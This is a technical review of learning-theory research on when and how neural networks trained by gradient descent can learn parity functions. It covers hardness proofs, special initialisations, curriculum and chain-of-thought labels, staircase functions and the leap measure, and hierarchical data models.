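With 10 bits of precision, ρ is about 0.001, and the networks in this construction can learn parities with batches of up to 127 examples. With batches of several million or more, they can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can. The theorems don't cover the sizes in between. With 24 bits of precision, the networks can learn parities with batches of up to about two million examples. The same results hold when every step uses the same fixed dataset, with the size of the dataset in place of the batch size b.

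A learner cannot extract examples this way from Yang's "honest" oracle, which draws new examples for every yes-or-no query. But a gradient has an entry for every weight, so it contains many averages over the same batch, which together can identify a single example.

Ordinary networks fail on large parities even though ordinary training often uses batch sizes and precision well within the favourable range. The architecture and starting weights must therefore matter too.

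### The parity of all the bits

A statistical query learner can simply output a single fixed target, such as the parity of all n bits, so the bounds so far do not cover this case. It is still hard for neural networks to learn. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on images of a 13 × 13 grid. Each square was black with probability one half, and the label was whether the number of black squares was odd or even. After up to 80 passes through 1,000 training images, the network fitted them but did no better than guessing on new images. Gaussian elimination would have needed fewer than 200 examples, even if the label had depended on an unknown subset of the squares.

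Symmetry partly explains this failure. If the starting weights are independent and have the same distribution, no bit has an advantage over another. A network that could learn the parity of the first 50 of 100 bits could then learn the parity of any other 50, and there are about 10²⁹ such parities. Learning this whole class is hard, so learning any one member is hard for such a network. The argument weakens as the parity includes more of the remaining bits, because there are only 100 parities of 99 bits and only one of 100. Abbe and Boix-Adsera published a hardness result based on symmetry in 2022 and left the full parity as an open problem.

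*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent fails on large fixed parities when the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training starts from Gaussian weights and adds Gaussian noise to them at every step. The loss is minus the correlation between the output and the parity, so it is 0 when the two are uncorrelated and −1 when the network is perfect. For any fixed parity of k bits, with k large enough, the loss almost certainly stays within exp(−k/18) of zero unless the number of steps or the size of the network is exponential in k. This happens even though a network with k + 1 hidden units can represent the parity exactly.

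Their proof examines the gradient for a single hidden unit. A ReLU unit has a switch that is 1 when its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the gradient depends on how strongly this switch correlates with the parity. When all the weights are equal, the switch is a majority vote, and its correlation with the full parity of 101 bits is about 0.04 in magnitude. For Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir proved that the mean squared correlation is below 6 exp(−k/4), which limits the root-mean-square correlation to about 0.000008 for 101 bits. With such small gradients, the weights drift almost as they would from noise alone.

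Gradient descent fails in practice on parities much smaller than the theorem covers. With starting weights of variance 1, the minimum number of hidden units and 1,000 steps, the theorem requires a parity of about 1,700 bits, while experiments show failure at 30. The theorem also assumes noise at each step with the same variance as the starting weights, which is a lot for an ordinary training run. Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for squared loss, but only for a network with a single ReLU unit.

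### Starting from random signs

Equal first-layer weights would give the hidden units a usable correlation with the full parity. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that weights of equal size but random sign also work. If each first-layer weight is set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip, a network with one hidden layer can learn the full parity, or any parity that omits only a fixed number of bits, in polynomial time.

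This works for the full parity because the sum each unit receives determines the answer, up to a sign that is the same for all inputs. A unit with weights w₁, …, wₙ, each +1 or −1, receives the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, which are also ±1. As with the sum of bits described earlier, this sum determines the parity of the products, which is the parity of the x's times the fixed sign w₁w₂⋯wₙ.

The correlation between the ReLU unit's output and the parity is of order 1/√n. If the output weights start at zero and the loss is minus the correlation between the network's output and the parity, one step of full gradient descent makes each output weight proportional to its unit's correlation with the parity. With enough units, the network then classifies every input correctly. The proof requires on the order of n⁴ units for the full parity and n⁶ for a parity that omits two bits. With clipped ReLUs,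 whose output cannot exceed a fixed limit, on the order of n² units are enough for the full parity.

Gaussian weights break this relation because flipping different bits changes the sum by different amounts, so even and odd inputs can give almost the same sum. Abbe and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent from Gaussian weights fails on every parity of at least half the bits. Its accuracy exceeds one half by at most an exponentially small amount, unless the network or the number of steps is exponentially large. Their theorem holds for a wide range of noise levels, so it doesn't depend on the heavy noise in Shoshani and Shamir's result.

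They also studied weights between these two cases, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the random signs. For the full parity, learning still succeeds if s is at most of order 1/n and fails if s is above some constant. Nobody has proved what happens in between.

The proofs that gradient descent fails use what Abbe and colleagues call gradient alignment, the mean squared difference between the gradient on the true labels and the gradient on random labels, averaged over the starting weights. If the alignment starts tiny and stays tiny as random noise moves the weights, training on the parity stays close to training on random labels. This condition is easiest to check when the loss is minus the correlation, because random labels then give an average gradient of exactly zero and only the noise moves the weights. The theorems cover only this loss. The evidence for the hinge loss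 is numerical and comes from a single ReLU unit with up to 30 inputs, where the alignment still fell very quickly for Gaussian weights.

Experiments with a more typical network gave similar results. Abbe and colleagues used three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU units and trained all layers on the full parity of 50 bits, with the hinge loss and batches of 64. Test accuracy fell as the noise level s increased, both with a fixed dataset and with fresh examples at every step. At s = 0.1 and 0.2 the network still learned something, but with larger numbers of bits it learned nothing at these levels.

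Other simple sets of weights failed too. One replaced a fraction of the random signs with zeros, but a first-layer unit with a zero weight on even one bit has zero correlation with the full parity. Another drew the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Flipping a bit with weight ±2 changes the sum by 4, while flipping one with weight ±1 changes it by 2, so the sum no longer determines the parity. Random signs seem to be a special case, and networks usually start from Gaussian or continuous uniform weights.

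So for the full parity, gradient descent can be weaker than statistical queries when it trains a standard network and stronger when it trains one of the specially built networks.

### Hard to learn without false minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even without spurious local minima. A spurious local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, although a better setting exists elsewhere. People often picture failed training as a ball stuck in such a minimum, a shallow valley in a landscape whose height is the loss.

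Tree tensor networks pass information from the leaves of a tree to its root. Each node combines its inputs by a rule that is linear in each input separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. To compute a parity, the network represents each bit as the vector (1, 0) or (0, 1), and every node computes the XOR of its inputs. A tree with n − 1 nodes can then compute the parity of n bits.

Furman and colleagues consider squared loss and any target that the tree can represent exactly. They prove that a local minimum is global, with zero loss, if its weights have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this property if the starting weights have it. Without the property, spurious local minima can exist, but from any weights with nonzero loss there is still a path to lower loss along which the loss never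 increases.

Because the trees can represent every parity of their inputs, Kearns's bound applies, and full gradient descent with limited precision cannot learn the whole class efficiently. Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from very flat saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction eventually leads down. They prove that, apart from global minima, the slope can be zero only where some node uses fewer dimensions than it has available.

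For the full parity, they examine the setting in which every entry in every node is ½, so the tree gives equal weight to "even" and "odd" for every input. Within a small distance r of this setting, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For 64 bits and r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻³³, while near an ordinary saddle point the loss can fall in proportion to r², or 0.01. The exponent is n/2+1 because the tree's output cannot begin to follow the parity until the root and all n/2 leaves, each of which reads two bits, have changed.

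This calculation describes the landscape around one point. It doesn't show that training from ordinary starting weights passes near that point. Nor does it show that the full parity on its own is hard for these trees, since Kearns's bound covers only the class of parities as a whole. The gradient bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also applies to these trees, and it holds at any weights chosen in advance, not only near saddle points.

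## Which parities do neural networks learn, and how?

Ordinary networks often learn parities of three or four bits hidden among a few dozen. Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of two, three and four bits among 10, 20 and 30 fair bits. They used multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer), single neurons with wave-like activation functions, and small transformers. They also varied the loss, the distribution of starting weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024 examples). In almost every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in 5 or more of 25 runs. The transformers and the narrowest perceptrons needed batches of at least 16.

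Training time grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the total number of bits, k is the number of bits in the parity, and α is a small constant that depends on the network. This is close to the statistical query bound of about n^k and far below the 2ⁿ steps needed to search all subsets. But the exponent rose for larger n, so the trend may not extend far beyond the sizes tested.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then climbed quickly to 100%. Several observations count against the idea that training searches at random for the right bits, although the sudden climb looks like such a search succeeding. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no early success in a million runs. Training time depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. Adding hidden units soon stopped shortening the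 training, although more units would keep speeding up a random search.

### How the first gradient favours the right bits

The gradient for one weight of a ReLU unit shows how training can find the relevant bits. If the loss is minus the correlation with the label, then apart from its sign, this gradient is the average of the parity times xᵢ times an indicator that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the parity by xᵢ removes bit i if the parity contains it and adds it otherwise. So for a parity of k bits, the gradient is a Fourier coefficient of the indicator, of degree k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for the others.

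With equal weights, the switch is a majority vote, whose coefficients shrink as the degree rises from 1 towards the middle. For a parity of four bits among 31, the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.0025 on each relevant weight and 0.00028 on each of the others. An average over two million examples has a sampling error of about 0.0005, which is small enough to detect the difference. For a parity of k bits among n, this difference, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap, is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1).

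Starting weights that are random signs give gradients of the same size. With these weights, Barak and colleagues proved that a network whose width depends on k but not on n learns any parity of an even number k of bits, if each batch has on the order of n^k log n examples. The relevant bits stand out after one step. The theorem does not cover Gaussian weights or small batches, although the experiments succeeded with both. Shoshani and Shamir's limit for Gaussian weights is consistent with these successes, because it does not rule out learning when k is as small as four.

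Barak and colleagues explain the long plateau with a simpler network. It splits the input into k blocks, each containing one bit of the parity, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. Under the average gradient, the weight on each parity bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other parity bits, and all remaining weights stay fixed. With three blocks of 100 bits and every weight starting at 1, the weights on the parity bits take about 80% of the training time to grow fivefold. Accuracy is still only about 52% at that point, because the other 99 bits in each block usually outweigh the parity bit. Accuracy then rises to 100% in the remaining fifth of the training time.

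The ordinary networks also made this kind of hidden progress. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew throughout the plateau. The same measure behaved differently when the labels were random.

With a small fixed dataset, a network may memorise the training examples long before it predicts new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) studied grokking in several tasks, including parities of three bits among 40. The researchers examined the last layer separately from the earlier layers, whose output is the network's internal representation of an input. They assessed this representation by measuring how few random dimensions of it were enough for a flat boundary to separate the two labels. The representation improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the last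 layer fitted the training examples.

### Sign descent and the statistical query bound

The theorem of Barak and colleagues requires about n^(k+1) examples in total to learn a parity of k bits among n. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on k. For three bits among 100, this lowers the count from 10⁸ to 10⁴ before those factors are included.

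The training method, sign stochastic gradient descent, moves each trained weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. It skips this move if the gradient's size is below a threshold. Each step also shrinks all trained weights by a fixed fraction. The network has one hidden layer, whose units raise their weighted sums to the power k. The first-layer weights start as random signs, and the output weights are random signs that stay fixed.

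In such a unit, the average gradient on an irrelevant weight is exactly zero, because the derivative of a k-th power has degree k − 1 and cannot contain a product of k + 1 bits. The irrelevant weights therefore shrink towards zero. On a relevant weight, the sign of the gradient depends on the unit's output weight and its other relevant weights. In about half the units, the gradient step exactly cancels the shrinkage, so the relevant weights keep their starting values. In the rest, the relevant weights shrink too.

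After O(k log n) steps, only units that read the k relevant bits still contribute significantly to the output, and their sum is proportional to the parity. For two bits, for example, (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂.

The proof assumes fair bits, noiseless labels, k at most of order √n, fresh batches of about n^(k−1) examples, and a number of hidden units at least of order 5^k. Each example supplies n gradient entries per unit, so the total is about n^k queries, which matches the statistical query bound. Choosing the k-th power also gives the learner the number of bits in the parity. Kou and colleagues have no proof for ReLU units, and they note that sign descent may work less well if the data is in an unfamiliar coordinate system.

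A method that matches this bound still needs far more data than Gaussian elimination. Kou and colleagues also cite a network by Suzuki and colleagues that needs a number of examples proportional to n, but its width and training time grow exponentially with n.

### Trading width for precision and time

A wider network can find a parity from less precise gradients if its hidden units differ enough from one another. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) measures this variety by effective width, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units to a chosen accuracy. A thousand nearly identical units therefore have an effective width close to 1.

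Suppose each hidden unit reads only a pool of s bits. A unit whose pool contains k − 1 of the k relevant bits can reveal the remaining one, with a signal of order s^(−(k−1)/2). Smaller pools give stronger signals, but the network needs more pools to cover every possible parity, on the order of (n/s)^(k−1) log n. Learning therefore requires very precise gradients when a few units read all the bits, while coarse gradients are enough when about n^(k−1) units each read a handful.

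Singh and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithms, for a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights. If averaging over N examples gives a gradient error of about 1/√N, the result is

N × effective width ≈ n^(k−1).

For three bits among 100, the product is about 10,000, so ten times the effective width would allow a tenth of the examples. This conversion from precision to examples is exact only while the hidden units stay fixed, but they change during training.

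Singh and colleagues trained networks on three-bit parities among n = 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits, and summed the effective width over all training steps until the network reached a set accuracy. The total grew roughly as n², as predicted. This is a weak test of the exponent, because the largest n was little more than twice the smallest. The method also gives only an upper estimate of effective width. With ten bits, increasing the width kept reducing the time needed to fit the training examples, but beyond a certain point it stopped reducing the time needed to predict new ones.

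### Larger parities among fewer bits

The difficulty of a parity depends on how many candidates the learner must distinguish, not just on k. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained perceptrons and transformers on parities of half the input bits. A three-layer perceptron reliably learned a parity of 8 bits among 16 from 8,000 examples, and one of 11 bits among 22 from 80,000. There are 705,432 candidate parities of 11 bits among 22, fewer than the 3.9 million of 4 bits among 100.

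The three-block transformers also learned a parity of 8 bits among 16 from 8,000 examples. With training fixed at 10,000 steps, though, they did worse when given larger datasets. When every batch contained new examples, they failed on all inputs longer than ten bits. The table gives their average accuracy on a parity of 9 bits among 18, first with 10,000 steps and then with steps proportional to dataset size.

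| Training examples | Training / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Proportional number of steps | Training / test accuracy, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 3,000 | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 10,000 | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 30,000 | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100,000 | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the data, while with 80,000 examples it did not even learn the training set in the time allowed. At 8,000 examples the two budgets are the same, so the five-point difference in test accuracy suggests how much these averages vary between sets of runs. Paren also found that training on a tenth of the 80,000 examples for the first 90% of the steps, and then on all of them, worked better than switching earlier. This schedule repeats some examples more often but gives the learner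 no new information.

In Paren's other experiments, some labels were wrong, and the perceptrons often memorised them. The transformers handled the noise better but did worse on larger parities. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

Easier clues can also keep a network from learning a parity. Paren combined one parity that always gave the right label with five simpler features that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly. But they had trouble learning to use the reliable parity once it involved five bits out of ten, unless each simpler feature was just one bit out of two.

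### Easier inputs first

Biased inputs make much larger parities learnable, because each relevant bit then correlates with the label on its own. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, train first on inputs that are mostly +1 or mostly −1 and then on fair bits. They tested this on a parity of 20 bits among 100, using a network with 100 hidden units. In one version, each bit was initially +1 with probability 0.95. Each relevant bit then has a covariance of about 0.026 with the label, as calculated earlier, while the other bits have none, so 10,000 examples would be enough to identify the relevant bits clearly.

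Cornacchia and Mossel found that a fully connected network trained only on biased inputs could fit them perfectly and still make many errors on fair ones. In this example, biased inputs contain about five −1s on average, while fair inputs contain about 50. The network identifies the relevant bits in the first phase, on biased inputs, and learns their parity on typical inputs in the second. For even k, Cornacchia and Mossel proved that the total computation is polynomial in n, with an exponent that does not depend on k.

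The extra information comes from labels for inputs that someone has chosen to be biased. Choosing these inputs doesn't require knowing the relevant bits, but many real datasets don't let anyone choose the inputs. The biased inputs must also follow the same rule as the unbiased ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that equal one parity when few bits are +1 and another parity otherwise, and proved that a fixed number of changes in bias cannot make all of them learnable.

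*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removed the need for specially requested inputs. Its dataset already contains a small share of biased examples. The learner identifies them by counting −1s and trains on them first. In a randomly ordered batch, the fair examples dilute the signal from the biased ones, leaving it proportional to the biased examples' share of the data. Both ways of training use the same distribution of examples, so the advantage comes only from the order.

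Training on the biased examples first has a modest proven advantage. If fewer than one example in n⁴ is biased, where n is the number of input bits, a small network trained in this order can learn a parity of a fixed number of bits in about n steps. Noisy gradient descent on shuffled data needs at least about n² steps for parities of six or more bits. For 100-bit inputs, this condition means fewer than one biased example in 100 million, and the lower bound also assumes batches of more than 10¹⁶ examples. In experiments, Abbe and colleagues found that training on the biased examples first helped in a much wider range of settings.

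*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) proposes a more gradual schedule, starting with strings that contain few −1s and raising the limit on −1s in stages. It also points out that when the bits are biased, rewriting a parity in terms of each bit's difference from its mean gives lower-degree terms on subsets of the same bits.

### Labels for intermediate results

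A learner can also build a large parity from small ones if the training data includes the steps. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, pair the k relevant bits, multiply each pair, then multiply the results in pairs until one value remains. For k = 32, this takes 31 multiplications. These products form the chain of thought, which is the intermediate results a model produces before its answer.

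The transformer has one layer and starts by giving equal attention to all earlier positions. For each product in the chain, the gradient includes the average of that product times each pair of earlier values. This average is 1 for the correct pair and close to zero for the rest, so one gradient step raises the attention on the correct pair. A fixed function then turns the average of the two bits into their product, which is 1 when the average is ±1 and −1 when the average is 0.

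Kim and Suzuki proved that one step is enough to learn any such parity from slightly more than n² examples if the network receives the correct earlier values while it learns each product, a practice called teacher forcing. For a parity of 32 bits among 64, these intermediate labels replace a search over about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates with 31 separate searches, each over at most 4,371 pairs.

Without teacher forcing, errors in early products cause errors in later ones. Kim and Suzuki prevent this by running the network on extra random, unlabeled strings. If a product is nearly always −1 on these strings, the network has not learned it yet, and the method sets the later results to zero. With this check, the proof needs log₂ k steps, or five when k = 32.

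They tested the approach on 64-bit inputs with 100,000 examples. For a parity of 32 bits, a network trained only on the final label made no progress in 350 passes through the data. With intermediate labels but neither teacher forcing nor the check, the network learned some early products, but its final answer never improved. Adding either teacher forcing or the check allowed it to learn the full parity. The experiment is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the theorem, because the theorem's lower bound for training without intermediate labels grows very slowly unless the dataset is exponentially large.

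The intermediate labels show the learner how to divide the problem, which the final label alone does not. They also give each part of the network its own error to reduce. In the tree networks of Furman and colleagues, separate labels for the nodes should remove the difficulty caused by the very flat saddle points.

### What this implies for data

Ordinary training can learn a parity label of degree 3 or 4 if the number of variables is moderate. Learning a parity of k bits among n variables takes about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 variables, that is about a million examples for a three-bit parity and a billion for a four-bit parity. A 30-bit parity among only 100 variables would need about 10⁵⁸ examples, so no realistic increase in data or computing power would let this kind of training learn it.

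A network could still learn a 30-bit parity from a real dataset if the variables are biased, or if the dataset includes enough simple examples or records partial results. If the dataset has none of these features, a trained network's failure to use such a parity is almost no evidence that the data lacks one.

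## What is staircase structure, and why does it help learning?

Labels for intermediate results make a large parity learnable because they divide it into small steps. Some functions already contain such steps. Take three relevant bits among n fair ones, and let the label be the number

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

This function has degree 3, like the parity x₁x₂x₃, but a learner can find its terms by adding one bit at a time. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) calls it a staircase function. Under the paper's general definition, whenever a staircase function has a term of two or more bits, it also has a term made of all but one of those bits.

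One experiment compared a staircase of ten terms with a single ten-bit parity, both on 30-bit inputs. A five-layer ResNet, a network in which each layer adds a correction to its input, learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity with the same settings. It learned the staircase's terms in order, starting with x₁, then x₁x₂, and so on up to the product of all ten bits.

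### How training climbs the staircase

A single hidden unit shows the mechanism. Suppose it applies a smooth function σ to its weighted sum, all its input weights start at zero, and its output weight is fixed at 1. At first, the network's output is small, so the error is close to the label f(x). Under squared loss, gradient descent then changes the weight wᵢ at a rate equal to the average of f(x) · xᵢ · σ′, where σ′ is the slope of σ at the unit's current sum.

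At the start the sum is zero for every input, so the slope is the same for all of them. Each wᵢ then changes at a rate proportional to the correlation between the label and xᵢ alone. That correlation is 1 for x₁ and zero for every other bit, so only w₁ grows.

Once w₁ is nonzero, the slope is roughly a constant plus a multiple of w₁x₁. The rate for w₂ now includes the average of x₁x₂ · x₂ · w₁x₁, which is w₁, so w₂ starts to grow. When both weights are nonzero, the slope also contains a multiple of w₁w₂x₁x₂. Combined with the term x₁x₂x₃, this makes w₃ grow at a rate proportional to w₁w₂. The weights on irrelevant bits stay at zero throughout.

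If all the constants are 1, the weights begin as w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8, where t is the training time. At t = 0.1 they are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125. At t = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.008. The third weight is much smaller than the other two, but its growth no longer depends on those two becoming large together by chance.

When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, w₁ changes at a rate proportional to w₂w₃, and the same pattern holds for the other two weights. If all three start at zero, none of them moves. Real networks start from small random weights, typically about 1/√n in size, so the signal for each relevant weight is about 1/n. For 100 bits, that is a hundredth of the signal for x₁ in the staircase.

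### The merged staircase and the leap

The 2021 definition is stricter than this mechanism requires. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, neither x₂ nor x₃ is a term on its own, so the function is not a staircase. Training can still learn it, because w₂ starts to grow before w₃, whose growth depends on it. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) therefore requires only that the terms can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit that no earlier term contains.

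Some functions of n bits depend on only a fixed number of them, and the learner isn't told which. A network with one very wide hidden layer, trained in small steps on fresh examples, can learn such a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if the function has the merged-staircase property. If the function has the property, the network can learn it from that many examples for almost every choice of the function's coefficients.

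The exceptions come from symmetry. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ stays the same if x₁ is swapped with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. Training then keeps w₁ equal to w₂ in every unit, so the network gives x₂x₃ the same coefficient as x₁x₃, although only x₁x₃ appears in the target. Unequal coefficients in the target would normally make w₁ and w₂ differ.

The general proof also uses an unusual activation function, a power of 1 + x whose exponent is about 17 million for three relevant bits. For plain staircases such as f, a wide range of smooth activation functions work.

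The leap measures how much harder a function is to learn when it skips a step. Each ordering of the function's terms has a largest number of new bits that any one term introduces, and the leap is the smallest such number across all orderings. A merged staircase has a leap of 1. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, because x₂ and x₃ first appear in the same term, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3.

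Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced this measure in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step learns a function of leap L in about n^(L−1) steps, or n steps when L is 1. Each step updates n weights per hidden unit, so the total computation is about n^L, or n² when L is 1.

The table applies the conjecture to several functions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is for methods, such as kernel methods, that fix their features in advance and train only the weights on them. The amount of resources they need depends on the function's degree, and lower-degree terms don't reduce it.

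| Target | Degree | Leap | Training steps (one example each) | Examples with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | n | n³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 | n | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | n² | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 6 | 3 | n² | n⁶ |
| x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 6 | 6 | n⁵ | n⁶ |

A leap of 2 takes barely more training than a leap of 1. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, once the network has found x₁, the weights w₂ and w₃ each grow at a rate proportional to the other. They would never move if both started at exactly zero, which is why this function fails the 2022 condition. With random starting values of about 1/√n, they grow exponentially, so the delay is only of order log n.

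A function can have a high degree and a much smaller leap. Abbe and his co-authors trained a network with 300 hidden units on a function of 100 input bits, x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄. The network learned the four terms one after another, with a plateau in the error before each large leap. The largest leap is 5, so the formula gives about 10⁸ steps, compared with 10²⁶ for the 14-bit parity alone.

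The conjecture covers fair bits and Gaussian inputs, with a fixed number of relevant variables and squared loss, and excludes a negligible set of coefficients. The proof that learning succeeds covers only Gaussian inputs, nested terms like those in the example, and networks with one hidden layer, trained by a modified procedure that trains the layers separately and restricts the size of the weights. For fair bits, Abbe and colleagues proved that any learner using only noisy correlations with the label needs at least order n^L queries.

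### A large parity on top of single bits

The leap counts new bits, but not how many earlier terms a learner must combine. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of all n single bits plus the parity of half of them. The parity contains no new bits, so the function is formally a merged staircase with a leap of 1, even though a learner must combine n/2 earlier terms to form the parity.

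Yet the single-bit terms don't help, because they include every bit and so don't show which half belongs to the parity. A learner can subtract them from the label, but for n = 100 it must still learn an unknown parity of 50 bits. The function doesn't meet the 2021 definition, which would require a term with 49 of those 50 bits. It also doesn't contradict the theorems about merged staircases and leaps, because they apply when the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows, and here all n bits are relevant.

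A network may fail to learn a parity even when single-bit terms reveal exactly which bits belong to it. The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues notes that an ordinary network could identify all the relevant bits and still struggle to express a large parity of them. Its remaining task would be much the same as learning the parity of all its inputs.

Ren, Wang and Lee's own definition limits the number of terms that a learner combines at once. They start with all the single bits as known features. In each round, the learner may add any term of the target that is a product of at most D known features, where D is a constant. If this procedure eventually reaches every term, the target is a hierarchical staircase function. With D = 2, the degree can double in every round. For eight bits, one example has these levels:

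- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The function is a weighted sum of all the levels, and each level has an equal share of the squared weight. The sum includes the parity of all eight bits, but a learner only has to combine two features at a time.

With 1,024 bits, the same construction has ten levels and 1,023 terms. Each round tests at most about 2.1 million products, out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible parities. Ren and colleagues proved that a network with about as many layers as the target has levels can learn such functions in polynomial time. Their network's layers multiply features explicitly, and the training method fits one coefficient at a time and discards small coefficients.

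The number of examples in the theorem is polynomial, but for 1,024 bits it is more than 10³⁴ per layer. This bound is probably very loose, because the smallest coefficient is about 0.014, and roughly a million examples would be enough to distinguish that from zero in every test.

Some functions with yes-or-no labels are also hierarchical staircases. One example is a decision tree in which each variable appears at most once. This excludes large parities, because a tree that computes one must check the same bits on many branches. Another example is the addressing function, which uses some bits to select which of the others is the label. With one address bit a and two data bits y₁ and y₂, the label is ½(y₁ + y₂ + ay₁ − ay₂), where each product multiplies an existing term by a.

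Ren and colleagues also proved that networks with a constant number of layers, polynomial width, smooth activations and tightly bounded weights cannot represent the doubling functions. Such a network is close to a polynomial whose degree is far below √n. The doubling functions have at least a third of their squared weight on terms of degree √n or more, so the network misses those terms. The number of layers must therefore grow with n, and a number proportional to log n is enough.

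This separation between constant and logarithmic depth depends on the restriction on weights. A single unit with a cosine activation can represent the full parity, but the length of its weight vector grows like √n. For two hidden layers, the theorem's bound on the weights grows more slowly than n^(1/4096), which is about 1.003 for a million bits. The result describes the limit of extremely large n and doesn't cover ReLU units.

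### Trees of production rules

The functions so far have independent inputs. Images and sentences have parts made of smaller parts, and several models imitate this with a tree. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of these, the random hierarchy model, which has the label at the root. A production rule replaces the label with a short string of s symbols, further rules replace each of those with s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m alternative expansions, called synonyms, and the model picks among them at random. Each string has only one possible parent, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the leaves to the label.

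With eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms per symbol and three levels of pairs, an input has eight leaves and there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about (number of classes) × m^L examples, where m is the number of synonyms per symbol and L is the number of levels. That is 4,096 here. Networks with one hidden layer, which the researchers tested on two-level trees, needed a fixed share of all possible inputs. Deep networks did equally badly when trained in a "lazy" regime, where their internal features hardly change, so depth alone was not sufficient.

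Deep networks can start learning because low-level symbols are correlated with the label. Cagnetta and colleagues choose the rules at random, so by chance some low-level symbols are more common under one parent than under another. Each level weakens this correlation by a factor of about √m, which multiplies the number of examples needed to detect it by m.

The correlations also show which strings are synonyms. Once the parent symbol is fixed, the choice among its synonyms does not depend on the label, so they all have the same correlation with it. A network can therefore group strings by their correlation with the label and replace each group with one symbol, which removes a level of the tree. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms and measured how much a trained network's internal representation changed. The change became small at the same number of training examples where accuracy rose.

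### Rules that behave like parities

Random rules usually leave a parent correlated with at least one of its children, but some don't. Suppose every symbol is a bit and the four possible pairs of children are split evenly between the two parent values. There are six ways to do this. In four of them, the parent is a copy of one child or its negation. In the other two, the parent is the parity of the children or its negation, so knowing one child doesn't help predict the parent.

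If every level uses a parity rule, the label is the parity of all the leaves, up to a fixed sign. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, and any 1,023 of them are independent of the label. The hierarchy is still there, and a learner given labels for the hidden symbols could find the rules easily, but without those labels it has no correlation between a single leaf and the label to start from. Even one level of parity rules removes all such correlations, although groups of leaves may still be correlated with the label.

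Larger alphabets have rules of the same kind. With three symbols, the parent can be the sum of its two children modulo 3, which makes each child symbol equally common under every parent. If the rules use all nine pairs, 12 of the 1,680 possible assignments have this property. With four symbols, the fraction is about one in 109,000. Randomly drawn rules will almost never have this property at every level, but the rules behind real data may not resemble a random draw.

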